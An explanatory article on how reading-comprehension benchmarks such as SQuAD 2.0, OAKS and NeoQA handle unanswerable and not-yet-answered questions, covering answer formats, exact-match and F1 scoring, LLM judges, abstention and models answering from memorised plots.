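# Unanswerable and "not yet known" questions in reading benchmarks: answer options, abstention and scoring

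## How reading benchmarks mark answers, and why some questions have none

A reading benchmark is a test in which a language model answers questions from a supplied text, which may be one encyclopedia paragraph or a whole novel. The benchmark's makers record a correct answer to each question in advance, called the gold answer. A marking procedure compares the model's reply with it. Researchers use the scores to compare models with one another and with people.

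For a long time, most reading benchmarks contained only questions that the text answered. A reader who knows the answer is there can pick the likeliest phrase without checking whether the text answers the question. With unanswerable questions, whose answers a reader can neither find in the text nor infer from it, the reader can no longer assume that an answer exists. The correct response to such a question is an NA answer, meaning any reply or option saying that the text gives no answer. Marking NA answers is harder than it looks, partly because of how benchmarks mark ordinary answers.

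### Spans, free text and multiple choice

In the span format, the answer is a stretch of the text. The best-known example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers. One paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold answer is "gravity". The full collection has 107,785 question-answer pairs. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of such datasets, lists the format's advantages: people need to write only the questions, and the limited range of possible answers makes it easier to define a correct one. The drawback is that span questions leave little room for interpretation, or for anything the text implies without stating.

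Free-text formats remove that restriction and let the model answer in its own words, as it would for an ordinary user. For NarrativeQA, a benchmark on books, crowdworkers wrote both questions and answers from plot summaries. According to the survey, the gold answer is probably not the only correct one, so a person or a program has to decide whether a differently worded reply means the same thing.

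Multiple choice avoids this problem by listing the possible answers under the question. Marking is then trivial, and the question can ask about things the text only implies. But plausible wrong options are hard to write, and a question is worthless if its wrong options are easy to rule out.

The format also determines what an NA answer looks like. In multiple choice, it can be one of the listed options, such as "none of the above", so the model doesn't have to generate it. A span benchmark needs a special signal for NA because there is no span to highlight when the answer is missing. In free text, a model can express NA in dozens of ways. The survey describes QuAIL, a multiple-choice benchmark that combined questions on the text, questions needing general knowledge and unanswerable questions. Human test-takers, unlike models, struggled to decide whether to make an educated guess or mark a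 question as unanswerable.

### Exact match, word overlap and LLM judges

Exact match gives a reply full credit if it is identical to a gold answer after some simple clean-up, and no credit otherwise. If a question has several gold answers, matching any one of them is enough. The official marking script for the second version of SQuAD, of which *neural-question-generator / evaluate-v2.0.py* is a public copy, puts the text in lower case, deletes punctuation, deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. "The gravity." therefore counts as "gravity". Because the script also deletes decimal points, it treats 9.35 and 93.5 as the same answer.

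Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. The script treats the reply and the gold answer as two bags of words, without regard to order, and counts the words they share. Precision (P) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reply. Recall (R) is the number of shared words divided by the number in the gold answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Human annotators of the original SQuAD answered one question with both "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". Suppose the first is the gold answer and the second is the reply. After clean-up, the gold answer has four words and the reply has two, both of which appear in the gold answer. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, but exact match is zero. On the original test, humans scored 86.8% on F1 but only 77.0% on exact match, more because of differences like this than because of real disagreement.

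Exact match penalises generative models more than human annotators, because the models compose their answers and seldom copy a span. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives an example about the travelling salesman problem, where one gold answer is "round trip through all sites in Milan" and longer versions add the limit of 10 km. A model that replies "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores zero. F1, which measures word overlap, gives the reply only partial credit. The reply shares eight words with the closest gold answer and scores 0.57, roughly what a half-wrong answer might get. F1 can also give credit to a wrong answer, since "after 1914" scores 0.5 against a gold answer of "before 1914".

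The usual remedy now is an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's replies. The judge receives the question, the gold answer and the reply, sometimes with the text as well, and decides whether the reply is correct. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They collected eight models' answers to questions from four reading datasets and marked 1,288 of those answers by hand. Exact match had a correlation of 0.22 with the human marks, and F1 had 0.40. The best of three judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85, and the weakest, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached 0.65. Exact match gave one of the eight models no credit in the sample, often because the gold answer was a bare number and the model had added a unit, as in "38 years".

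A good judge is therefore much better at marking ordinary answers, but it still makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues found judges reliable on numbers and less reliable on job titles, though only one person marked each item in the human comparison, so the human standard is itself somewhat uncertain. Recognising an NA answer is a separate task. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets on questions a model ought not to answer outright, used a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide whether a reply withheld a definite answer. The judge was right on 88% of a hand-marked sample, which is accurate enough to compare models that differ widely but not models a few points apart.

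### SQuAD 2.0 and the empty answer

By 2018 systems had overtaken the human exact-match score on the original SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, attributed part of this success to the guarantee that every question had an answer in the paragraph. A system only had to select the span that seemed most related to the question, and could skip the harder step of checking that the text supported that span as the answer.

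Rajpurkar and his co-authors responded with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the existing answerable ones. Most unanswerable questions in earlier datasets were easy to detect. One common method paired a question with a different paragraph, often so unrelated that simple word matching could expose the mismatch. SQuAD 2.0 therefore required each question to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A system that looks for the name of a legal instrument near the right words will return the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

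Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions, up to five for each paragraph, with answerable questions from the original dataset as models. The researchers dropped questions from anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, because those workers had often misunderstood the task. They also read 100 of the unanswerable questions. In 21, the writer had swapped a name, number or date for another. In 20, the writer had used an antonym, for instance asking what led to the decline of rainforests when the text explains their spread. Another 24 asked for something on which the paragraph was neutral. Seven were answerable, so about 93% of the labels were correct.

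About half of all wrong replies to unanswerable questions, from both systems and people, exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the question's writer had planted. When the same systems were trained and tested with machine-made unanswerable questions instead, the best F1 score was at least 15.4 points higher.

For an unanswerable question, the script accepts only an empty string, so F1 is 1 if the reply is empty and 0 if it contains anything. An explanation that the paragraph does not name the treaty therefore scores zero, as does the word "unknown", unless somebody converts the reply to an empty string before marking. Other benchmarks accept other wordings. The rule suited the systems of 2018, which scored possible answer spans instead of writing sentences. They also produced a probability that the question had no answer, and returned an empty string when that probability passed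 a threshold. Each system's threshold was the one that gave the best F1 score on a separate development set.

In the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions (48.9%) have no answer, compared with one third in the training set. The best of the three systems first tested scored 66.3 F1, against 89.5 for people. Leaving every answer blank would have scored 48.9. The same design had reached 85.8 on the original SQuAD, only 5.4 points below the human score there. That human score came from one person's answers and probably understated what people can do. For SQuAD 2.0, an average of 4.8 people answered each question and the majority answer counted, so some of the wider gap comes from measuring human performance better.

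Models closed the gap with humans in ten months, from the first result in May 2018 to a human-level score in March 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of progress in AI. On the official SQuAD leaderboard, an ensemble of models built on Google's BERT passed the human score, with 89.47 F1 against 89.45. By June 2021 the top entry had reached 93.2 F1 and 90.9% exact match.

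Those were all specialised systems, trained on the benchmark's own training questions. General-purpose chat models at first scored far lower. Sekharan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 scored 18.12% exact match, largely because it gave substantive answers to questions that had none. Their own experiments used 10,000 questions from the public validation set and gave models a set way to indicate "no answer". Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.66% without any training on the task. Fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 raised the much smaller Llama 3 8B from 56.88% to 90.94%, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 94.24% after fine-tuning.

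Fine-tuning surely taught the small model some of the annotators' conventions, such as where a span starts and ends and what counts as unanswerable, so it would be odd to conclude from its higher score that it reads better than the large general models. The same study has evidence for this. When an LLM judge gave credit for replies that meant the same as a gold answer, Claude's score rose to 92.81 and Gemini's to 91.67, which reversed their order. The judge was then shown the answers these models had given to questions labelled unanswerable, with the passage and question but not the label, and it accepted more than 90% of them as supported by the text.

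Sekharan and colleagues do not treat the disagreements behind that last figure as proven labelling errors, and a judge can mistake a planted answer for a correct one as easily as the model that gave it. Still, if 7% of the labels are wrong, as the 2018 hand check suggests, about 350 of the 5,010 questions labelled unanswerable in this sample do have an answer, and a model that finds it loses the mark. Among high-scoring models, differences in exact match on SQuAD 2.0 are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at recognising when a text does not contain the answer.

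### With and without a tempting wrong answer

High scores on SQuAD 2.0 also did not carry over to other texts, at least for the models of the time. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of unanswerable question, using the one-sentence text "John was born in New York." The question "Where did John marry?" is called competitive because the text contains a place, which is the expected type of answer, but it is the wrong place. The question "When was John born?" is non-competitive and ought to be easy, because the text contains no date or time.

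A small test of "where" and "when" questions about events in single sentences has 238 answerable questions, 250 competitive unanswerable ones and 246 non-competitive unanswerable ones. A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 78.40 F1 on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. On the new test, it scored 20.8 on the competitive questions, 28.46 on the non-competitive ones and 62.39 on the answerable ones.

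The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 seems to have learned what unanswerable questions look like in that dataset, and much less about how to check a text for an answer. The dataset's design could explain the poor result on the easy questions. SQuAD 2.0 required a plausible wrong answer in every paragraph, so a model trained on it sees few cases where nothing of the right type is present. But the model did even worse on the competitive questions, which are the sort it was trained on.

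A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers first trained the model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral (the first sentence leaves it open). The score on non-competitive questions rose from 28.46 to 75.61, and on competitive ones from 20.8 to 46.40. When they merged "neutral" with "follows", so that the model learned only to separate contradictions from everything else, the scores rose only to 47.15 and 26.00. The improvement evidently came from practice in telling "the text leaves this open" apart from both "yes" and "no". The model is of BERT's generation, so these figures do not describe current models, but the distinction between competitive and non-competitive questions is still useful for checking any benchmark. If most of a benchmark's unanswerable questions are non-competitive,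 a model can pass by matching types.

### The ways an answer can be missing

SQuAD 2.0 marks all its unanswerable questions the same way, though an answer can be missing for different reasons. In a story invented to illustrate this, Ada, a ship's carpenter who has never married, sails nonstop from Hull to Bergen. Two captains are aboard, one of them a passenger. On the second night somebody cuts the ropes of the mainsail. A reader who has finished the first chapter, and knows this much, is asked the following questions.

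| Kind of missing answer | Question | Why there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | What did Ada pay for her tools? | No chapter mentions the price. |
| Not yet revealed | Who cut the ropes? | Chapter nine will name the cook. |
| False premise | Why did the ship put in at Aberdeen? | It made no stop. |
| Not applicable | Name of spouse? (put to every character in turn) | Ada has none. |
| Underspecified | How old is the captain? | The question fits two people. |
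| Unknown to anyone | How many herring were in the North Sea that night? | Nobody has ever known. |

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use three grounds: the question omits needed information, the supplied text omits it, or no one knows the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their datasets into six scenarios, which they say overlap and do not cover everything. Two of the six, questions whose answer has changed since the model's training and questions that depend on personal opinion, matter less for reading tests, where the answer is supposed to come from the text. Their list also includes a useful test, whether more detail would help. More text could supply the price of Ada's tools, but more text about the voyage would not establish the number of herring.

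Underspecified questions are a separate category, which *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) divides by what the wording leaves unclear. A question may lack a part that it needs, as in "Is Ada tall enough?", which doesn't say for what. It may contain a word or a reference that fits more than one thing, as with the captain. Or its general meaning may be clear while the standpoint or the level of detail stays open, so that the answer to "Where is Ada?" could be "on deck" or "in the North Sea". In each case the text may contain good answers, but the reader may not know which one the questioner wants. Asking for clarification is then a better response than reporting that the text doesn't contain an answer.

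Some of the other categories are hard to tell apart. A false premise and a question that does not apply can rest on the same fact. If Ada never married, "Why did Ada leave her husband?" wrongly asserts that she had a husband, while a blank for his name on a form only allows for the possibility. "Not stated" and "not yet revealed" call for the same reply at the end of chapter one, and only someone with the whole book can tell which label is right. A benchmark that marks each question at only one point in the text can ignore this difference, but it matters when the same question is repeated as the text grows, as OAKS (March 2026) does with novels, because a reply that was right after chapter one can be wrong after chapter nine.

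Some evidence suggests that the difference also affects models. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a question was answerable. A probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 worked well on another dataset with information missing from the passage, and vice versa, scoring 0.77 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then applied probes trained on single questions to conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one turn at a time. In 74 to 98% of the conversations, the probe classified the information as complete before it was, on average by one to two turns. But conversations differ from passages in many other ways. Probes trained on the conversations themselves did far better, but no better than a classifier that saw only which words the user had typed, so the change of format may explain the result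 as much as any special difficulty with "not yet".

The label "NA" hides these differences. Even SQuAD 2.0 uses the same empty string for several kinds of unanswerable question. One question asks who discovered the plague bacterium, *Y. pestis*. The answer isn't in the paragraph, but it is in any history of medicine. Another asks "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" This question has a false premise, because the paragraph describes a charge that the broadcaster waived on a condition. A model that leaves both answers blank gets full marks, whether it noticed the false premise or merely failed to find a phrase that fitted. Under exact match, a model that points out the condition scores nothing, even though it has shown more understanding.

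## Questions asked before the text has revealed the answer

A question is "not yet known" if the text read so far does not answer it but a later part does. In the story of Ada's voyage, "Who cut the ropes?" is not yet known until chapter nine names the cook. A benchmark that uses such questions needs a separate gold answer for each point in the text where it asks them.

A reader can name a culprit too soon, or can over-abstain by still giving the NA answer after the culprit is revealed in chapter nine. A test that asks the question only once, at the end of the book, can detect over-abstention but not a premature guess.

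### How OAKS repeats its questions

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced OAKS (Online Adaptation to Continual Knowledge Streams), which tests whether models keep up with facts that change while a text is still arriving. Each text is split into chunks of about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. After every chunk, the model receives the text up to that point and answers all the questions again, without seeing its earlier answers.

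OAKS-Novel, one half of the benchmark, has 870 multiple-choice questions on 39 novels. The readme of Adobe Research's *OAKS* data release gives the same number of questions but only 19 novels. The books run from 26 to 286 chunks. Questions have 5.5 options on average, and the gold answer changes an average of 4.7 times. The other half, OAKS-BABI, has 1,224 free-text questions about short synthetic sentences scattered through unrelated novels, which describe who went where and who picked up what. Both halves are scored by exact match, although a few equivalent answers are accepted in OAKS-BABI, such as "0" for "Unknown" in counting questions.

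Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions on the novels. Eighteen paid freelancers who had already read the books then chose an answer for every chunk and copied the sentence that justified each change of answer. They also rewrote or threw out weak questions, and the final set is 55% of the size of the first. Because they knew how the books ended, their instructions told them to use only the current and earlier chunks. The quality of the gold answers depends on how well they followed that instruction.

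Every OAKS-Novel question includes the option "We cannot answer this question at this point" (NA). Annotators chose NA until the relevant information appeared, and if an answer needed evidence from several chunks, they waited for the last piece. When a chunk added nothing new, they kept the previous answer. Once they had chosen another answer, they could not return to NA, and if none of the existing options fitted, they had to write a new one.

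So NA can be the gold answer only in an unbroken run at the start of a book. The answer to every question changes at least twice, so none stays NA until the end. OAKS-Novel therefore contains questions that a book has not answered yet but none that it never answers, which would exclude a question about the price of Ada's tools.

### A sample timeline from *Pride and Prejudice*

Kim and colleagues illustrate the design with the question "What is Elizabeth's opinion of Mr. Darcy?" and show gold answers for 19 chunks.

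| Chunks | Gold answer |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | NA |
| 4–9 | He is proud and disagreeable |
| 10–13 | He is dishonest and breaks his word |
| 14–16 | She is offended by his view of her |
| 17 | He is proud and disagreeable |
| 18–19 | She is ashamed of her prejudice and respects him |

The option that she loves him is not correct in any of these chunks. A system that always chose NA would be right in three of the 19.

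According to a note under the timeline, it is a demonstration and may not match the real gold answers. It can't be literally accurate, because nineteen chunks of 2,000 tokens cover only about the first quarter of the novel, and Elizabeth becomes ashamed of her prejudice after reading Darcy's letter, which comes past the halfway point. The timeline still represents the format fairly. NA comes first and never returns, but a substantive answer can return, as "proud and disagreeable" does in chunk 17.

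### Where the one-way rule runs into trouble

The rule assumes that later text can change an answer but cannot make the question unanswerable again. This is sensible for most questions. If Ada was last on deck and the next forty pages are about the cook, the best answer to "Where is Ada?" is still "on deck", and the rule prevents the answer from reverting to NA just because recent chunks don't mention her.

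Suppose that in chapter ten her bunk is empty and nobody can find her. "On deck" is now false and the one-way rule forbids NA, so the annotator has to add an option such as "missing". That option is defensible, because the text does report that she is missing. But the model's list then includes both "missing" and "We cannot answer this question at this point". Both are reasonable answers, and exact match gives credit for only one. The models' prompt does not mention the one-way rule. Its instructions are to assume that a state persists until the text changes or contradicts it, and to choose the NA option if the text does not contain the information.

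A lie is harder to deal with. Say a deckhand swears in chapter four that the passenger cut the ropes, then admits in chapter six that he made it up. A careful reader now knows no more about the culprit than after chapter one, except that one accusation was false. NA seems plainly right, but the rule excludes it. The annotator could write "somebody not yet identified", which means the same as NA. Or the annotator could have stayed with NA in chapter four, on the ground that an accusation reveals nothing, but the instructions do not cover how far to trust a witness. The closest guidance is that a character who hears an explanation counts as understanding it only if the text explicitly shows this.

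Kim and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by how they word their questions. They replaced a question about how Darcy's assessment of Elizabeth's appearance evolves with one about his latest assessment. For *The Phantom of the Opera*, they ask which term the text has most recently introduced for the man who lives there. Such questions always have an answer once the text has given any account at all. The sample question about Elizabeth is similarly about her current opinion of Darcy. She thinks him dishonest because Wickham has lied to her, and the gold answer is right for as long as she believes the lie. "Did Darcy cheat Wickham?" would have been much more awkward to annotate.

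An explicit instruction for flashbacks is not to treat a memory of a past location as the current state. If Ada remembers her childhood in Whitby while at sea, her current location is still the sea. This rule works in a story with a clear present. *Frankenstein*, another of the sample books, consists mostly of what Victor Frankenstein tells a ship's captain years later, so on a strict reading nearly all of it is flashback. The sample timeline for Victor's "primary goal" instead follows the events in the order he tells them. A flashback can also contain the answer to a question. If chapter nine reveals the cook's guilt through his memory of that night, it answers "Who cut the ropes?", because the question was about a past event.

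The rule is still reasonable because it gives annotators a single answer for each chunk, which they need to label hundreds of questions dozens of times each. But it penalizes models that return to NA for good reasons. This effect is probably small in the books' quieter stretches and larger in mysteries, one of the novels' three genres.

### How well models keep up

For each question, OAKS accuracy is the share of chunks at which the model's answer matches the gold answer. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. The table gives results in percent for eight of the 14 models and also breaks down the OAKS-Novel results by how often the gold answer changes. The expected score for random choice on OAKS-Novel is 18.6%.

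| Model | OAKS-Novel, all | 2–3 changes | 4 changes | 5–19 changes | OAKS-BABI, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.9 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 73.0 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.6 | 75.2 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.7 | 73.4 | 64.9 | 59.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.2 | 70.1 | 60.5 | 56.6 | 37.8 |
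| GPT-OSS 120B | 54.6 | 62.8 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 41.2 | 32.9 | 30.6 | 24.7 |

Every model in the table does worse on the OAKS-Novel questions whose answers change most. Across all models, accuracy falls from 65.4% on questions with two or three changes to 53.0% on those with five or more. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and each score comes from a single run, since one pass through OAKS-Novel takes about 67,000 separate answers. Newer models have very likely passed these scores, so the pattern is more informative than the absolute numbers.

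Some wrong NA answers may also come from the set-up. The average novel has 150,600 tokens, but several of the models could take in only about 131,000. For those models, the researchers dropped the earliest chunks as new ones arrived. If a fact appears only in chapter two and that chapter has been dropped, a model that answers NA is marked wrong even though the text it still has does not contain the answer.

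Kim and colleagues also divide the errors by when they occur. A phase is a run of chunks with the same gold answer. Acquisition latency counts the wrong answers in a phase before the first right one. If a question has C chunks, and the model's first right answer in phase k comes at the phase's τₖ-th chunk, its latency is

(1/C) × Σ (τₖ − 1),

summed over the phases in which the model is right at least once. The phase-miss rate adds up the full length of the phases in which it is never right. What they call distraction susceptibility counts wrong answers that come after the first right one in the same phase. All three are shares of the total number of chunks, so together with accuracy they add up to 100%.

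On the Austen timeline, suppose a hypothetical model still answers NA in chunks 4 and 5. It then switches to "proud and disagreeable" and keeps that answer through chunks 10 to 13, missing the whole dishonesty phase. It is also wrong in chunk 15 and right everywhere else. Its accuracy is 12 out of 19 (63%), with two chunks of latency (11%), four of phase misses (21%) and one of distraction (5%).

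On OAKS-BABI, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 120B have almost the same accuracy, but missed phases account for 30.3% of chunks for Gemma and 15.1% for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS changes its answers more often and reaches the right one in more phases, but it also switches away from it more often, with a distraction rate of 38.8% against 26.5% for Gemma. Latency is the smallest of the three errors for nearly every model in this analysis, between 5% and 9%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering cut its missed phases from 22.3% to 7.0% and raised its accuracy from 43.2% to 56.2%. On the novels, the same change lowered its accuracy slightly, from 67.3% to 65.6%.

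### Why the totals cannot show early guessing

For a study of NA answers, the most interesting part of OAKS is the stretch before the first revelation, but Kim and colleagues count it as one more phase and do not report separate scores for it. One model might guess "proud and disagreeable" in chunks 1 to 3 of the Austen timeline and make no other mistake. Another might correctly answer NA there but miss the phase in chunks 14 to 16. Both would get the same scores (84% accuracy, a 16% phase-miss rate, and zero latency and distraction), even though the first invents answers and the second is slow to notice a change of mind.

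The format also encourages early guesses, because the options include every answer that will be correct at any point in the book, and the model sees them from the first chunk. For example, an option saying that Elizabeth is ashamed of her prejudice gives away much of the plot.

Another statistic does separate these two models. Kim and colleagues use "prescience" for cases where the gold answer changes, the model's answer stays the same, and the model is now right, which means it was already giving the new answer when that answer was still wrong and the text had not yet revealed it. The first imaginary model would count as prescient at chunk 4, but the second never would if it kept answering "dishonest" through chunk 16. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro was prescient at 13.9% of the answer changes in OAKS-Novel. The other models ranged from 4.2% for Qwen2.5 7B to 16.0% for the smallest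 Gemma, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning, which had an unusually low 1.2%.

However, these percentages don't measure early guessing or memory of the novel. They pool all changes of answer, and only the change from NA to the first substantive answer bears on early guessing. A model can also count as prescient because it kept an old answer. If it settles on "proud and disagreeable" in chunk 4 and never changes, it is wrong from chunk 10 to chunk 16 and counts as prescient in chunk 17, when the old answer becomes right again. The results for OAKS-BABI support this. Its facts are synthetic, so there is no plot to remember, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate there is 14.1%, almost the same as on the novels. For both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, prescience on OAKS-BABI was higher without reasoning, and so was the rate of keeping outdated answers.

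Separate scores would need no new annotation, because OAKS already has a gold answer for every chunk. Other benchmarks do report separate scores, such as *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of memory over long real-world conversations, which lists accuracy on answerable questions next to the rate of abstention on unanswerable ones. A port of the Codex agent answered 44.5% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 80.4% of the unanswerable ones. Supermemory, which was run on two people's conversations, abstained on all of one person's unanswerable questions but only 63.2% of the other's, a difference that a single total would have hidden.

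### When the model already knows the novel

A model whose training data included *Pride and Prejudice* has information that a reader at chunk 3 lacks. Before the text reveals the answer, the model can lose points by answering from memory when NA is correct. Afterwards, it can gain points by remembering an answer it failed to find in the text. In both cases, the score depends on memory as well as reading.

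Kim and colleagues removed titles, author names and tables of contents from the novels, and their prompt forbids using prior knowledge of the story, "even if you recognize it". An explicit ban is at least the better kind of instruction. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) compared prompts that explicitly restrict a model to information from before a certain date with prompts that only set the scene ("Assume today is May 1, 2009"), and the explicit prompts consistently let through less information from after the date.

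Telling models to ignore what they know reduces its effect on their answers but leaves much of it, at least in forecasting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, had nine models forecast the outcomes of 477 questions. Some had been settled before the models' training data ended, so the models could know the outcome, and others afterwards. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, forecasts for the two groups would have been about equally good, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

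The later questions may have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked at questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek's average Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) was 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, though GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could know. The models' written reasoning did little to reveal the problem, since about 98% of it did not mention later events.

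These results come from forecasting and may not carry over fully to reading tests, since a half-remembered fact can shift a probability slightly where it might not change a multiple-choice answer. But the instruction worked worst on politics, where it closed only 33% of the gap, compared with 91% for business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. If they are right, much-discussed classics are a poor choice of text.

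Models can also use knowledge that they have correctly said a character lacks. In tests of role-play, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that most models could say what a character would know, but used information the character could not have when speaking as that character. The most reliable remedy was to keep the forbidden content out of the model's input. OAKS already does this by leaving out later chunks, but that cannot remove an ending the model has memorised. Even without memorised plots, models seem to struggle to separate what a character knows from what they have read. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, gave models short stories containing a fact that the main character could not know, and asked which of two things the character would do next. People were right 92% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 61% of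 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The most direct evidence from OAKS is an analysis of whether right answers on the novels rest on the right passages. An LLM judge compared the models' reasoning with the evidence that annotators had copied out. Both answer and evidence were right in 18.8% of the analysed cases, and the answer was right but the evidence wrong in 14.2%, so about 43% of the right answers had the wrong support. Kim and colleagues attribute these cases to prior knowledge or to a loosely related passage, without separating the two, so 14.2% could overstate how often models used their memory. It could also be too low, because a model that remembers the ending may still cite the correct passage, and because the analysis left out answers given without reasoning.

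Models are less able to answer OAKS-BABI questions from memory. The dataset replaces the names of people and places with invented strings, partly to avoid confusion with the surrounding novels, and its facts are arbitrary, so no model could know from training where a character last put something down. Kim and colleagues therefore rely mainly on OAKS-BABI to analyse how models update their answers. Replacing names would help less with the novels, because their plots would still be recognisable. For example, a model could recognise *Pride and Prejudice* from a landowner who insults a woman at a ball and later writes her a long letter.

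Benchmark makers can at least test whether a model is answering from memory. *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions on full-length novels, includes a closed-book check in which the model gets only the novel's name and the question. For a not-yet-known question, the check would also need to specify the reader's place in the book, because a remembered answer that is right at chapter thirty may be wrong at chapter three.

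### Invented news in NeoQA

Inventing the text is a more thorough solution. For *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten news events each, and 1,800 news articles about them. Changing the names was not enough here either, because a model could retell a real event with new names. So at each step GPT-4o proposed several mutually exclusive continuations, and a random draw decided which one happened.

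Each NeoQA question has seven options: the correct answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable". The researchers ask a model the same question twice, once with all the articles published up to the question's date and once with a necessary piece of information removed, which makes "unanswerable" the correct option. OAKS also changes the correct option while keeping the wording the same, but NeoQA removes only the necessary evidence and leaves the rest of the story in place. NeoQA also includes questions that are never answerable, because they either contradict the articles or ask for more detail than the articles contain. When people checked 350 items, the majority agreed with the benchmark's answer in 94% of them.

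NeoQA's main score, ADTScore, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable items (A) and on unanswerable ones (U):

ADTScore = 2AU / (A + U).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot make up for constant guessing with good answers elsewhere. Qwen2.5 32B had the best result, 53.2. With full evidence, it answered 79.4% of the questions that combine facts from two events. With part of that evidence removed, it identified only 41.7% of them as unanswerable, and it identified 26.7% of the questions that ask for too much detail. These were small and medium-sized models from 2024, but the larger GPT-4 Turbo had similar results on a sample of 499 items. It answered 88% of the two-event questions with full evidence and identified 25.3% as unanswerable with part of it removed.

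The models' errors depended on which piece of information was missing. One question asks what the writer of an article linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal doubted about a certification programme. One news story identifies the writer, and another reports her doubts. When the researchers removed the story reporting her doubts, models often chose one of the wrong options. When they removed the story identifying her, models mostly still gave the original answer, which accounted for 69.7% to 90.7% of their errors. The remaining text described someone's doubts but no longer showed that she was the person in the question. Readers halfway through a mystery novel are in a similar position, because they have read about plenty of suspicious behaviour that the text has not yet linked to the crime.

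Invented text keeps a model from remembering the answer, but the model can still guess which option sounds most likely. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 250 questions without the articles, each with four options and no "unanswerable" option. It correctly answered 24.4% of the questions about lengths of time, close to the 25% expected by chance, but 53.6% of the two-event questions. They found no obvious clues in the options and suspect that text written by one language model is easier for a related model to predict.

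### Questions put to a reader at other points

Chat histories also arrive in instalments, and a model is unlikely to know them already. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, with about 115,000 tokens of history per question in the shorter version. Thirty of the questions test abstention. The researchers made these by altering ordinary questions to assume something the user never mentioned, so the correct response is to say that one doesn't know. The sessions arrive one by one, but each question is asked only once, after the last session. No later session can supply the missing information, so these are false-premise questions rather than questions whose answer has yet to appear.

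Abstention is the correct response to 30 of the 500 questions, so a system that never abstains loses at most six percentage points. Those 30 are also among the hardest to mark. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts on 29 of 30 abstention replies from one model and 27 of 30 from another, while for most other question types it agreed on all 30. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026), whose company makes a memory product, had a second judge re-mark a run that scored 479 out of 500. The two judges disagreed on five of the 30 abstention questions and two of the other 470. Published scores at this level differ by only a few questions, so the ranking can depend on which replies a judge accepts as abstentions.

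*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a successor for web agents built from records of agents working on websites, requires more than its predecessor. Its abstention questions contain a wrong premise, which the model must identify to get the mark. On the other questions, the best model scored 14.1% without the records. No comparable figure exists for the novels in OAKS.

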